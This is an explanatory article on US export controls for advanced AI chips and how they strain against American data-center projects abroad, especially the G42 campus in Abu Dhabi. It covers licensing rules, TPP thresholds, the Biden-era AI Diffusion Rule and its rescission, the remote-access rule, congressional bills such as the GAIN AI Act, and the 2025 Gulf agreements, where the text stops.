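# Restricting China's access to AI chips while US companies build data centers abroad

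## How chip controls work and why building abroad strains them

The United States restricts the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. These chips are data-center processors, such as Nvidia's H100 and H200 and its newer Blackwell line, which companies install by the thousand to train and run AI models. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces US export controls, first required licenses for the chips and for computers that contain them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave China's military modernization as the reason.

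The US government also wants the rest of the world to run on American technology. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a November press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), repeated a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) Officials have known for years that this aim can conflict with the restrictions. When BIS revised its controls in October 2023, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap that US products left. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it shared the concern about putting US products at a disadvantage and meant to keep the controls as focused as possible.

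A campus planned for Abu Dhabi shows how building data centers abroad conflicts with keeping AI chips from China. The Emirati company G42 and several US partners intend to build a 5-gigawatt site that could eventually hold up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*. The Gulf states attract US companies with capital, energy and accommodating regulators, while builders in the United States face complex permitting and a shortage of grid power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025).

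Once the chips reach Abu Dhabi, they are outside US territory. Someone could ship a few racks of servers on to China, or a company in Shanghai could rent time on the servers over the internet without moving them. The US government could remove both risks by refusing to license the chips, but US companies would then lose the site and its electricity, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) would have a reason to look into buying from Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer. If the government approves the chips with conditions attached, someone has to enforce those conditions in a building that US inspectors cannot enter freely. US policy on data centers abroad has largely been an attempt to avoid all of these outcomes.

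### What needs a license

An export license is the government's permission for a particular transaction. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out who needs one, and they cover commercial goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. An exporter must establish what the item is, which country it is going to, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it, because any one of these can trigger a license requirement.

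The controls classify advanced AI chips under number 3A090, computers built around them under 4A090, and other products containing them under entries ending in ".z". A seller therefore cannot avoid the controls by shipping finished servers instead of loose chips. According to the National Law Review (2026), the controls also apply to associated software and technology.

The EAR covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and "transfers (in-country)", which are changes of user or use within a single foreign country. An in-country transfer can require a new license even if the chip stays in the same building. Chips that a company installs in a US data center have not been exported.

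US rules also apply to chips that never enter the United States. Nvidia designs its processors in the United States, but factories in Taiwan make most of them. The foreign direct product rule covers these chips. Under the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security has jurisdiction over certain foreign-made goods if they are the "direct product" of specified technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose major components are themselves such direct products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules* (2024), a reference table, divides each version of the rule into the technology used, the plant, the resulting product, and the destination or buyer that triggers the rule. A processor made in Taiwan can fall under the rule because advanced chip factories rely on US software and manufacturing equipment.

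The chip stays under that regulation after a foreign manufacturer puts it into a foreign-made board or server. The version of the rule for advanced computing now applies whatever the destination, and BIS kept that feature in its November 2026 overhaul, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Whether a sale under US jurisdiction needs a license depends on the country and the customer.

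### Countries, headquarters and review standards

The EAR sorts countries into lettered groups, and one country can belong to several. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists Iran, North Korea and Belarus, among others. The chip rules treat Macau the same way and count Hong Kong as part of China. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise concerns over national security and missile technology. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain closer partners.

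In 2022 the chip controls targeted China. The October 2023 revision extended the license requirement to every country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that is not also in A:5 or A:6. These countries included all six Gulf monarchies, Vietnam, Egypt and Kazakhstan (Mondaq, 2023). From then on, US companies needed a license to equip a data center in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi. When the UAE moved into Group A:5 in July 2026, BIS dropped the requirement there for transactions involving only preapproved entities but kept it for all others (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

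Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were not on the 2023 list. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), they began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, much higher than the size of their economies would suggest. BIS added a license requirement for these four countries and Brazil only in November 2026.

If the controls relied only on country lists, a Chinese company could avoid them by ordering chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. The headquarters test addresses this by treating a buyer as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer operates. The same rule applies to Macau and the other countries in Group D:5. BIS introduced the test in November 2023 and later moved it to a part of the EAR that the AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten. When the Trump administration announced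 in May 2025 that it would not enforce that Biden-era rule, it became unclear whether the test still applied. BIS confirmed in guidance issued on May 31, 2026 that the test had remained in force throughout, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* (2026) reported. BIS also said in the guidance that, until further notice, data centers could keep using chips that had arrived without a required license.

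When a company applies for an export license, BIS uses one of three standards. Under a presumption of approval, BIS expects to approve the application unless it finds a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, it expects to refuse, and few companies apply. Case-by-case review starts with neither presumption. BIS uses it for the five countries added in November 2026, weighing the effect on US national security, the quality of the country's own export controls and its cooperation with US enforcement.

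The October 2023 rule applied a presumption of approval to license applications for most destinations outside Group D:5, including the Gulf states, and a presumption of denial to those for China and for Chinese-headquartered buyers anywhere. Because exports to the Gulf still required a license, the US government could block large projects there despite the presumption of approval.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to case-by-case review for customers inside China, subject to a list of conditions. It kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. A Beijing company may therefore have a better chance of getting a license for H200s at home than for the same chips in its own data center in Malaysia. One argument for the difference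 is that the bureau attached its security and supply conditions only to direct exports from the United States. Still, the rule is hard to reconcile with the idea that chips become more dangerous the closer they are to China.

### How the rules measure a chip

To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, the EAR uses a score called total processing performance (TPP). The formula is:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

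MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of AI arithmetic, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The factor of 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number, so at a given speed, more precise arithmetic results in a higher TPP. Many chips run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so their TPP is the same either way.

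The National Law Review puts an H100's TPP at 15,832, based on the manufacturer's performance claims. That corresponds to 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second at 8 bits (2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832). A Blackwell B200 performs about 2,250 trillion per second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000 (2 × 2,250 × 8), roughly 2.3 times the H100's.

Chip sales to China are eligible for case-by-case review if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below a separate limit. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and falls below the TPP limit, while the B200 is far above it.

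When chips are scored individually, buyers can purchase more of the weaker ones instead. So in October 2023 BIS added a second test, "performance density", aimed at smaller data-center chips that would match restricted chips when combined. For whole installations, BIS uses aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. A rack of 72 B200s has an aggregate TPP of 72 × 36,000, or about 2.6 million.

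### Diversion and remote access

Chips in a third country can serve China in two ways. Diversion means physically moving a chip to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have it, and deliberate diversion is smuggling. Remote access means using chips in someone else's data center over a network, usually by renting capacity. By mid-2025, the Council on Foreign Relations saw "ample evidence" that Chinese firms were using shell entities to access leading US chips through cloud providers in Southeast Asia.

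The distinction between smuggling chips and using them remotely matters because a safeguard against one may do nothing about the other. Inspectors who checked the serial number of every server in a Malaysian data center would discover a missing rack, but they would not learn who is logged in to the racks that remain. Checking who owns the data center's customers would not catch a smuggler, who is not on the customer list. Remote access is also easier to undo, because a data center can cut off a tenant in an afternoon, while a chip that has reached China will probably stay there.

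The law has also treated diversion and renting differently. Diversion is an export, reexport or transfer, which the EAR has always covered. Whether the EAR covered renting was much less clear. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that the EAR did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The headquarters test stopped a Chinese company from buying chips for its own data center abroad, but on the common reading it did not stop the company from renting identical chips from a Malaysian or American provider.

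In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for public comment on the risks from companies that rent out computing capacity. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) did not create a license requirement specifically for data centers abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies until November 2026. BIS now maintains that some of these arrangements already needed a license before then, but this is contested.

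### What a gigawatt means

Companies and governments usually describe large data centers by their electricity supply, while export rules use chip counts or TPP. The plan for Abu Dhabi can be used to convert between them. Dividing 5 gigawatts by 2.5 million B200s gives 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and everything else on the site. At that rate, one gigawatt supports about 500,000 B200s, with a combined TPP of 500,000 × 36,000, or 18 billion. Matching that would take more than 1.1 million H100s.

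This is a rough guide. The 2.5 million was a ceiling for a site that nobody had yet built, and later chips may draw more power each, so that fewer fit into a gigawatt. It is good enough for judging scale, however:

- Media reports of the 2025 agreement with the UAE gave a limit of 500,000 chips a year. If all of them were B200s, that would be about one gigawatt a year.
- Saudi Arabia's plans came to around 1 gigawatt, but its initial order was for 18,000 chips, or some 36 megawatts at the same rate. Headline capacity can run far ahead of deliveries.
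- The AI Diffusion Rule would have given most countries a quota of 790 million TPP, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. That is about 22,000 B200s, or 44 megawatts. A single gigawatt would have used up nearly 23 such quotas.
- The remote access rule applies once a data center supplies more than 12 million TPP to Chinese-headquartered companies. It takes just 334 B200s to pass that mark, and they would need about two-thirds of a megawatt. A one-gigawatt site would cross the line by renting out less than a tenth of one percent of its capacity.

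The cost of a gigawatt of chips depends on the price per chip, which varies with the model and the contract. Every $10,000 in that price adds $5 billion to the cost of a gigawatt. At an assumed $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, the processors alone would cost $15 billion to $20 billion, excluding land, buildings, networking and power. Companies lobby hard over the details of the rules because a single license decision can put this much money at stake.

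### The measures in order

The table below lists the main measures since 2022 and whether each tightened or loosened the controls. Some affect China through channels other than data centers abroad. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) widened US jurisdiction over foreign-made goods and adjusted the controls on advanced computing and chipmaking equipment. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for the factories that make and package chips. These checks make it harder for a Chinese company to design its own processor and have it manufactured abroad. In November 2025, BIS (2025) suspended for one year a rule that had extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates.

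"On paper" marks the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. "No direct change" means a measure left the rules on that side largely unchanged, even if it altered the incentives.

| Date | Measure | China's access | Building abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips for China | Tightened | No direct change |
| Oct 2023 | Licenses for the Gulf and other countries; headquarters test | Tightened | Tightened |
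| Dec 2024 | Wider direct product rules; chipmaking equipment | Tightened | No direct change |
| Jan 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Tightened on paper | Tightened on paper |
| Jan 2025 | Due diligence for chip factories and packagers | Tightened | No direct change |
| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule; Gulf agreements | Loosened indirectly | Loosened |
| Nov 2025 | One-year suspension of the affiliates rule | Loosened | No direct change |
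| Jan 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200s to China | Loosened | No direct change |
| May 2026 | Guidance that the headquarters test still applies | Existing limit confirmed | No direct change |
| July 2026 | UAE joins Country Group A:5, with special limits | No direct change | Loosened |
| Nov 2026 | Remote access rule; licenses for five more countries; AI Diffusion Rule rescinded | Tightened | Tightened, with an exemption from the five-country requirement for US-headquartered companies that report their shipments |

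## The case for limiting chips abroad: the Biden rules

The Biden administration's policy on data centers abroad treated compute, the processing power that AI chips deliver, as a strategic asset. Officials wanted most of it to stay in the United States. In one sentence of a January 2025 fact sheet, the White House wrote that the country must "not offshore this critical technology" and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". These aims conflict, because other countries can run AI on American chips only if some compute is located abroad, so the administration planned to ration exports. Close allies would buy freely, China would get nothing, and everyone else would receive limited amounts under security conditions.

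The argument for rationing chips rests on how much AI development depends on them. Training and running the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of chips, and every major AI company is short of them, according to IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, a submission from a think tank that supported the policy. Chips are also easier to control than algorithms and data, which are easy to copy, because they are physical objects from a handful of suppliers and the US government already has jurisdiction over nearly all of the good ones. In a January 2025 paper for the research organization RAND, Lennart Heim therefore described compute as the leverage point through which the United States could shape where AI develops.

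In the preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule, published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS cited assessments by US intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security that advanced models could help non-experts develop chemical or biological weapons and could support cyberattacks. BIS also described benefits, including better access to healthcare and education, and concluded that the same models were valuable when used by vetted users under secure conditions.

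This position goes further than stopping smugglers. Its supporters would object to a very large cluster in Abu Dhabi even if the UAE could prove that no chip on its soil would ever reach a Chinese user, because a foreign government would then have power over a facility that could produce the most advanced AI. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion of Advanced Artificial* (2025), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the purpose of the rule as keeping "frontier AI training infrastructure" (infrastructure for training the most capable models of the day) in the United States and closely allied countries.

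### From China to the Gulf, 2022 to 2024

The administration arrived at this view in stages. In September 2022 Sullivan said in a speech that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later the administration issued its first controls, which applied to China. Exporters needed a license for chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best processors with slower connections, and legally sold them to Chinese customers.

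In October 2023, BIS removed the connection-speed threshold, which brought both chips under export controls. It also extended the license requirement to about 40 countries beyond China because it feared that Chinese companies would obtain chips through third countries. BIS reused existing country groups rather than drawing up a new list, and those groups happened to include the Gulf monarchies.

The license requirement gave Washington bargaining power. G42, the Emirati company behind the planned campus in Abu Dhabi, had used Huawei equipment and worked with Chinese companies. In January 2024 the chairman of a House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting G42. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud and to remove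 Chinese equipment from its operations. The two companies also gave the US and Emirati governments security assurances in a binding agreement.

The deal applied the Biden approach before there was a general rule. A country with ties to both the United States and China received American technology, and in return its leading AI company moved away from Chinese suppliers. But Microsoft was responsible for much of the daily policing, and it had just invested $1.5 billion in the company it was supposed to police. The deal was also negotiated individually, and US officials could hardly do that for every data center in the world.

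BIS's next step, in the fall of 2024, was the Data Center Validated End-User program, which let data centers abroad get advance approval to receive chips. It was similar to the bureau's existing list of "validated end users", trusted buyers in China and India to whom exporters could ship certain goods without applying for a license each time. BIS would review a data center operator's customers, ownership and security, and once it approved the operator, exporters could ship chips to the named sites without further licenses. The program did not settle how much computing power a country should have in total, a question the AI Diffusion Rule took up in January 2025.

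### Three tiers and the national caps

The AI Diffusion Rule required a license for advanced AI chips going to any country in the world and then softened the requirement according to destination. Perkins Coie numbered the resulting groups as tiers:

- **Tier 1** was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Buyers located and headquartered there needed no individual license.
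- **Tier 3** was Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, including China and Russia, where the presumption of denial continued to apply.
- **Tier 2** was everyone else, from the UAE and Saudi Arabia to India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Poland.

The limits depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where its servers were. An Indian company could not avoid the limits on India's tier by putting its servers in Germany, because the Tier 1 exemption excluded companies whose parents were headquartered outside Tier 1.

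BIS allocated each Tier 2 country 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 H100s, for 2025 through 2027 combined. It would presume approval of license applications until a country reached that total, then refuse further ones. A government could double its country's allocation by giving Washington assurances on matters such as export controls and technology security.

A Tier 2 country could have more chips than this number, because the regulation (BIS, 2025) included other routes that did not count against the allocation. Press coverage tended to treat the number as the maximum. The table converts each limit into H100s at 15,832 TPP each.

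| Route into a Tier 2 country | Limit | H100s, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a license | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses | 790 million TPP per country | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licenses after a government agreement | Up to 1.58 billion TPP per country | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion TPP per company per country | 100,000 |
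| Approved national operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion TPP per company per country | 320,000 |
| Approved universal operator | 7% of the company's own computing power per country | Depends on the company |

The exception for small orders was meant for universities, hospitals and research organizations, and the White House expected the great majority of orders to fall under it. BIS treated companies with the same ultimate parent as one buyer, so a company could not multiply its allowance by creating subsidiaries. But a smuggler with 20 shell companies that looked unrelated on paper could still have bought 34,000 H100s a year, 1,700 through each. BIS asked exporters to notify it before shipping an order of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, and buyers had to sign a certification. Both safeguards would have depended on someone at BIS noticing that the buyers were connected.

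### The two kinds of approved operator

The rule split the 2024 program for data centers in two. A company from Tier 1, such as Microsoft, could become a Universal Validated End User. One approval would let it build anywhere outside Tier 3, if it kept within limits on how its chips were spread geographically. A company from Tier 2, such as G42, could become a National Validated End User. It would need a separate approval for each country and would face a fixed ceiling that rose every quarter.

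BIS set the national operators' ceilings to keep their clusters about 12 months, or one chip generation, behind those it thought the most advanced models would need, according to The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). An Emirati company could therefore run a large and useful business while remaining about a year behind the frontier. National operators also needed an arrangement between their own government and Washington, and BIS could revoke their status if either side withdrew.

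BIS required both kinds of operator to meet the US government's security standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, with an accredited outside assessor certifying compliance every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and guards had to patrol around the clock unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to end their reliance on Chinese advanced chips and networking equipment, much as G42 had promised to do, and report almost any Chinese shareholding above 1 percent or $1 million. They could not let anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military move through the building unescorted.

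Each operator would tell BIS twice a year how many chips it had at each site. National operators would also hand over their customer lists and show that the chips were still in the approved country. BIS suggested they could do this by timing signals between the chips and secure servers nearby. An operator that broke the rules could lose its status in one country or worldwide, and losing it worldwide would have been a severe penalty for a US hyperscaler. The toughest requirements, on baseline security, cybersecurity and staff vetting, were not due to take effect until January 2026.

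### How much one US company could have built abroad

Universal operators had no fixed ceiling. Their limits were shares of the total computing power, measured in TPP, of the advanced chips that the company and its affiliates owned. Consider a US hyperscaler that owns the equivalent of one million H100s:

| Where the chips are | Largest share allowed | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere outside the United States | 50% | 500,000 |
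| All Tier 2 countries together | 25% | 250,000 |
| The UAE alone | 7% | 70,000 |

The limits overlap, so a chip in a Tier 2 country counts toward the limit for that country, the limit for all Tier 2 countries, and the limit for all chips abroad. If the company placed the full 500,000 chips abroad, at least 250,000 would have to be in Tier 1 countries such as Japan or Norway. To use its whole Tier 2 allowance of 250,000, it would need at least four countries, because three could hold only 210,000 at 70,000 each.

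The UAE's 70,000 H100-equivalents have a combined TPP of about 1.1 billion. That equals some 31,000 of the newer B200s, which would draw about 62 megawatts at the 2 kilowatts per chip derived earlier, compared with the 5,000 megawatts planned for Abu Dhabi. To place another 70 H100-equivalents in the UAE, the company would have had to own 1,000 more in total, so it could have expanded in the Gulf only as it expanded elsewhere.

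The UAE could have combined these routes. If the Emirati government had signed an agreement (100,000), G42 had won approval as a national operator and reached its 2027 ceiling (320,000), and four US hyperscalers of the size above had each used their 7 percent (280,000 in total), the country would have had, by a rough estimate, 700,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.6 gigawatts of B200s. That is 14 times the basic national cap, so critics who quoted only the cap overstated how tight the rule was. But the UAE would have needed favorable decisions from Washington at nearly every step to reach that total, which is only about an eighth of the planned 5-gigawatt campus, so the campus could not have gone ahead on schedule under the Biden rule.

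### The control on model weights

Limiting chips achieves little if someone can take the models trained on them. A model's "weights" are the billions of numerical settings it acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without paying to train it. The AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of the most advanced models under export control for the first time, with a threshold of 10^26 operations of training computation.

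An H100 performs up to about 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If large clusters achieve 40 percent of that in practice, a country that put its whole national allocation of 50,000 H100s into one cluster could have reached the threshold of 10^26 operations in a little under two months. A buyer with the 1,700 chips allowed under the small-order exception would have needed nearly five years, so that exception posed little danger on its own. The possibility of a single national cluster is one reason BIS did not rely on quantity limits alone.

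It also restricted what approved operators could do with their chips. Without permission, they could not train a model above the threshold at a site in Tier 2, or rent out capacity for such training to a company from outside Tier 1. They could adapt a finished model for a customer, using up to 25 percent of the computation used to train the original. They could still rent out chips for running models.

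License applications to export model weights were to be presumptively denied if the recipient was headquartered outside Tier 1. US and partner companies could still place their own models in secure data centers in Tier 2. The rule did not cover publicly downloadable weights or closed models less capable than the best published one, so the control would have loosened automatically as published models improved.

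BIS also claimed jurisdiction over foreign models by extending the foreign direct product rule to weights produced in data centers that used controlled US chips. An Emirati company that trained a sufficiently advanced closed model in Abu Dhabi would have needed a US license to send the weights to Riyadh, even if all its engineers were Emirati.

### The dispute over the rule

Industry attacked the rule before it was published. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, wrote in early January 2025 that it would hand most of the world market for AI chips to Chinese competitors. Nvidia made a similar argument on the day of publication. In September 2025, months after the Trump administration had declined to enforce the rule, Nvidia still called it "self-defeating" and "based on doomer science fiction" in a statement to Tom's Hardware (*'Doomer science fiction'*, 2025).

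Oracle had particular reason to worry, because limits expressed as shares favor whoever already owns the most chips. A hyperscaler with 200,000 H100-equivalents could have put only 14,000 of them in any one Tier 2 country, while a rival with a million could have put 70,000 there. The rule would have slowed a company trying to catch up by building wherever power was available.

Microsoft's complaint was narrower and harder for the drafters to dismiss. In a February 2025 blog post, Brad Smith objected to the numerical limits and to placing friendly countries such as Poland, Switzerland, Israel and the UAE in the middle tier. He argued that customers there would worry about American supply running out and would look to China, as many had done for 5G equipment. He did not ask the government to drop the security requirements, which Microsoft could meet and many of its competitors would have found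 difficult.

Governments in the middle tier resented the ranking itself. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in Tier 1, although goods are supposed to move freely within the EU's single market. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said on the day the rule appeared that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, a NATO member that hosts US troops, also protested.

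The drafters' replies come mainly from the documents they issued at the launch, a week before they left office. The White House answered the charge that the rule would choke off trade by saying that most orders would need no license and that approved US companies could place "hundreds of thousands of chips" abroad. The worked example supports this for the largest companies. BIS could answer the charge of science fiction with the intelligence assessments in its preamble, but these described what AI models might come to do and could not show that a cap on chips in Warsaw would prevent it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the department had considered allies' desire to share in the benefits of AI. BIS delayed compliance for 120 days and invited comments in the meantime.

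The drafters' case was weakest on the choice of countries. The White House said the 18 partners had strong protections for technology and interests aligned with those of the United States. That explains why Japan was included, but not why Poland or Portugal presented a greater risk than Spain, especially when goods can move among these three countries without customs checks.

The Biden administration also largely left unanswered the central commercial objection, that rationing would drive customers to China. Whether it would depends on how many good chips China can export, and neither the White House's fact sheet nor BIS's announcement gave an estimate. Supporters such as IAPS could reply that compute is scarce everywhere, so a buyer who turns down American chips will struggle to find others. If so, the United States would have lost few customers to the caps in the short run. But a country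 planning its data centers for the next decade might still hesitate to depend on a supplier that had already announced a limit.

### Who holds the position now

BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, and the rule's system of national caps has no obvious supporter in government. The idea that American chips should serve Americans first has more support, especially in Congress. The main proposal based on it was the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act, from Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican.

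The bill would have given US buyers a "right of first refusal" on advanced AI chips. Before exporting, a chipmaker would have to certify that it had offered the chips to American customers first, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025). The chipmaker would also have to fill outstanding US orders and could not offer foreign buyers a better price, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Roger Wicker, a Republican, and Jack Reed, a Democrat, backed the bill in the Senate.

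Accounts of the GAIN AI Act's reach differ. Early coverage described it as putting American buyers ahead of all foreign buyers, including those in allied countries. Banks spoke of exports to "China or other adversarial countries", and MacKenzie, in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, an article for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also described a restriction on sales to countries of concern. On that narrower reading, the bill would not have directly affected a data center in Abu Dhabi, since the UAE is not under a US arms embargo. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, nevertheless argued in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* that the bill would revive key features of the AI Diffusion Rule. It resembled the rule in favoring American buyers, but had none of the rule's tiers or national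 caps.

Critics thought the mechanism would damage the market for US chips even when no American buyer wanted them. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that a foreign buyer who knows someone else can take over the deal at the last minute has less reason to spend months negotiating it, and will offer less. It also found the bill's language vague enough to leave sellers unsure whether they had complied. Nvidia said its foreign sales "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything". If that is right, the certification would rarely have blocked a sale, and the bill's main harm would have been the delay and uncertainty that Brookings described. Supporters replied that American companies, especially startups, were already waiting a long time for chips.

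Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) noted that industry was divided over the bill, which would have given US customers priority in buying Nvidia's chips. Microsoft and Amazon supported it. Microsoft had opposed the Biden caps, which limited where it could build, but this bill would have benefited the company.

The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. A similar House proposal from Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi never reached a floor vote, according to Baker Botts' *America First for AI Chips*. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, had urged senators to remove the GAIN AI Act from the defense bill. Negotiators left it out of the final version after Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House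 support, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Senator Jim Banks had also introduced the act as a separate bill in November 2025, and it had not become law by June 2026, according to his office (2026).

Senator Jim Banks claims that the January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China absorbed the core principles of the GAIN AI Act. He has moved on to a successor, the AI OVERWATCH Act, and in July 2026 he secured its place in the Senate's next defense bill. One provision, according to his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), would require the Commerce Department to certify, before licensing less advanced chips for China and other countries of concern, that the exports will not undermine US supply. The government would therefore judge whether chips are scarce, and American buyers would have no right to buy the chips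 instead.

The politics have shifted in Banks's favor. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, and a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, added to bipartisan pressure for stricter controls. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Huang said that the highest-end chips should go to US companies. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting a bill to that effect. Eastland reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that congressional leaders had by then agreed to include the AI OVERWATCH Act in the final defense package. Congress had not yet voted on the package, and the chip measures she listed in it did not include the GAIN AI Act.

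## The case for supplying partners: the Gulf agreements and the UAE's new status

The Trump administration agreed with the Biden administration that compute is a strategic asset and that China should not have the best chips, but it disagreed about how to treat other countries. Its officials held that the United States leads by getting other countries to build on American chips, because a government that has spent tens of billions of dollars on Nvidia processors, and on the American software and cloud contracts that go with them, will find it costly to switch to Huawei later. On this view, capping the number of chips a country can buy turns away the customers Washington most wants to keep.

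Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing AI technology with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries, according to the law firm Steptoe. David Sacks, the White House adviser, played down the danger of smuggling, telling a conference in Washington in June 2025 that the chips sit in two-ton server racks that inspectors can easily count. Just Security reported that the administration also argued that China would sell AI chips to the Middle East if the United States did not.

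US cloud companies wanted customers as well as electricity. They could offer fast connections to nearly half the world's population from Abu Dhabi, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1*. The Gulf governments hoped to become AI powers themselves, and one executive based in Saudi Arabia described the region as the world's "third epicenter" of AI, after the United States and China.

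Officials also preferred to set terms country by country. A worldwide formula would set the same terms for Poland and the UAE, whereas in separate negotiations Washington can ask each government for what it can offer, such as capital, military cooperation or a break with Chinese suppliers. Washington can bargain this way only if it has something to withhold. The license requirement of October 2023 gave it that leverage over the Gulf monarchies, but Washington had none over Malaysia or Brazil.

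### The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule

On May 13, 2025, the administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) described the decision as a rescission, but legally it was a promise not to enforce the rule, whose text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS said that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, and that a replacement would follow.

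BIS issued three guidance documents the same day. The first warned that using certain advanced Chinese chips anywhere in the world risked violating US export controls, because BIS presumed that the chips' makers had broken those controls in designing or producing them. The second warned suppliers that they might need a license if they knew their chips would train AI models for Chinese companies and the models could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The third listed 11 warning signs of diversion. The warning about Chinese chips fitted the new policy, since foreign buyers would now face fewer limits on American chips and more legal risk in choosing Chinese ones.

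The decision removed the limit on how much BIS could approve, but chip exports to Abu Dhabi still needed a license.

### What the UAE and Saudi Arabia agreed to

Two days later, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments announced a framework for cooperation on AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* described a 1-gigawatt data center as the first part of the planned 5-gigawatt campus. G42 would build the campus and operate it with US companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would run the data centers and sell "American-managed cloud services throughout the region" (The National, 2025).

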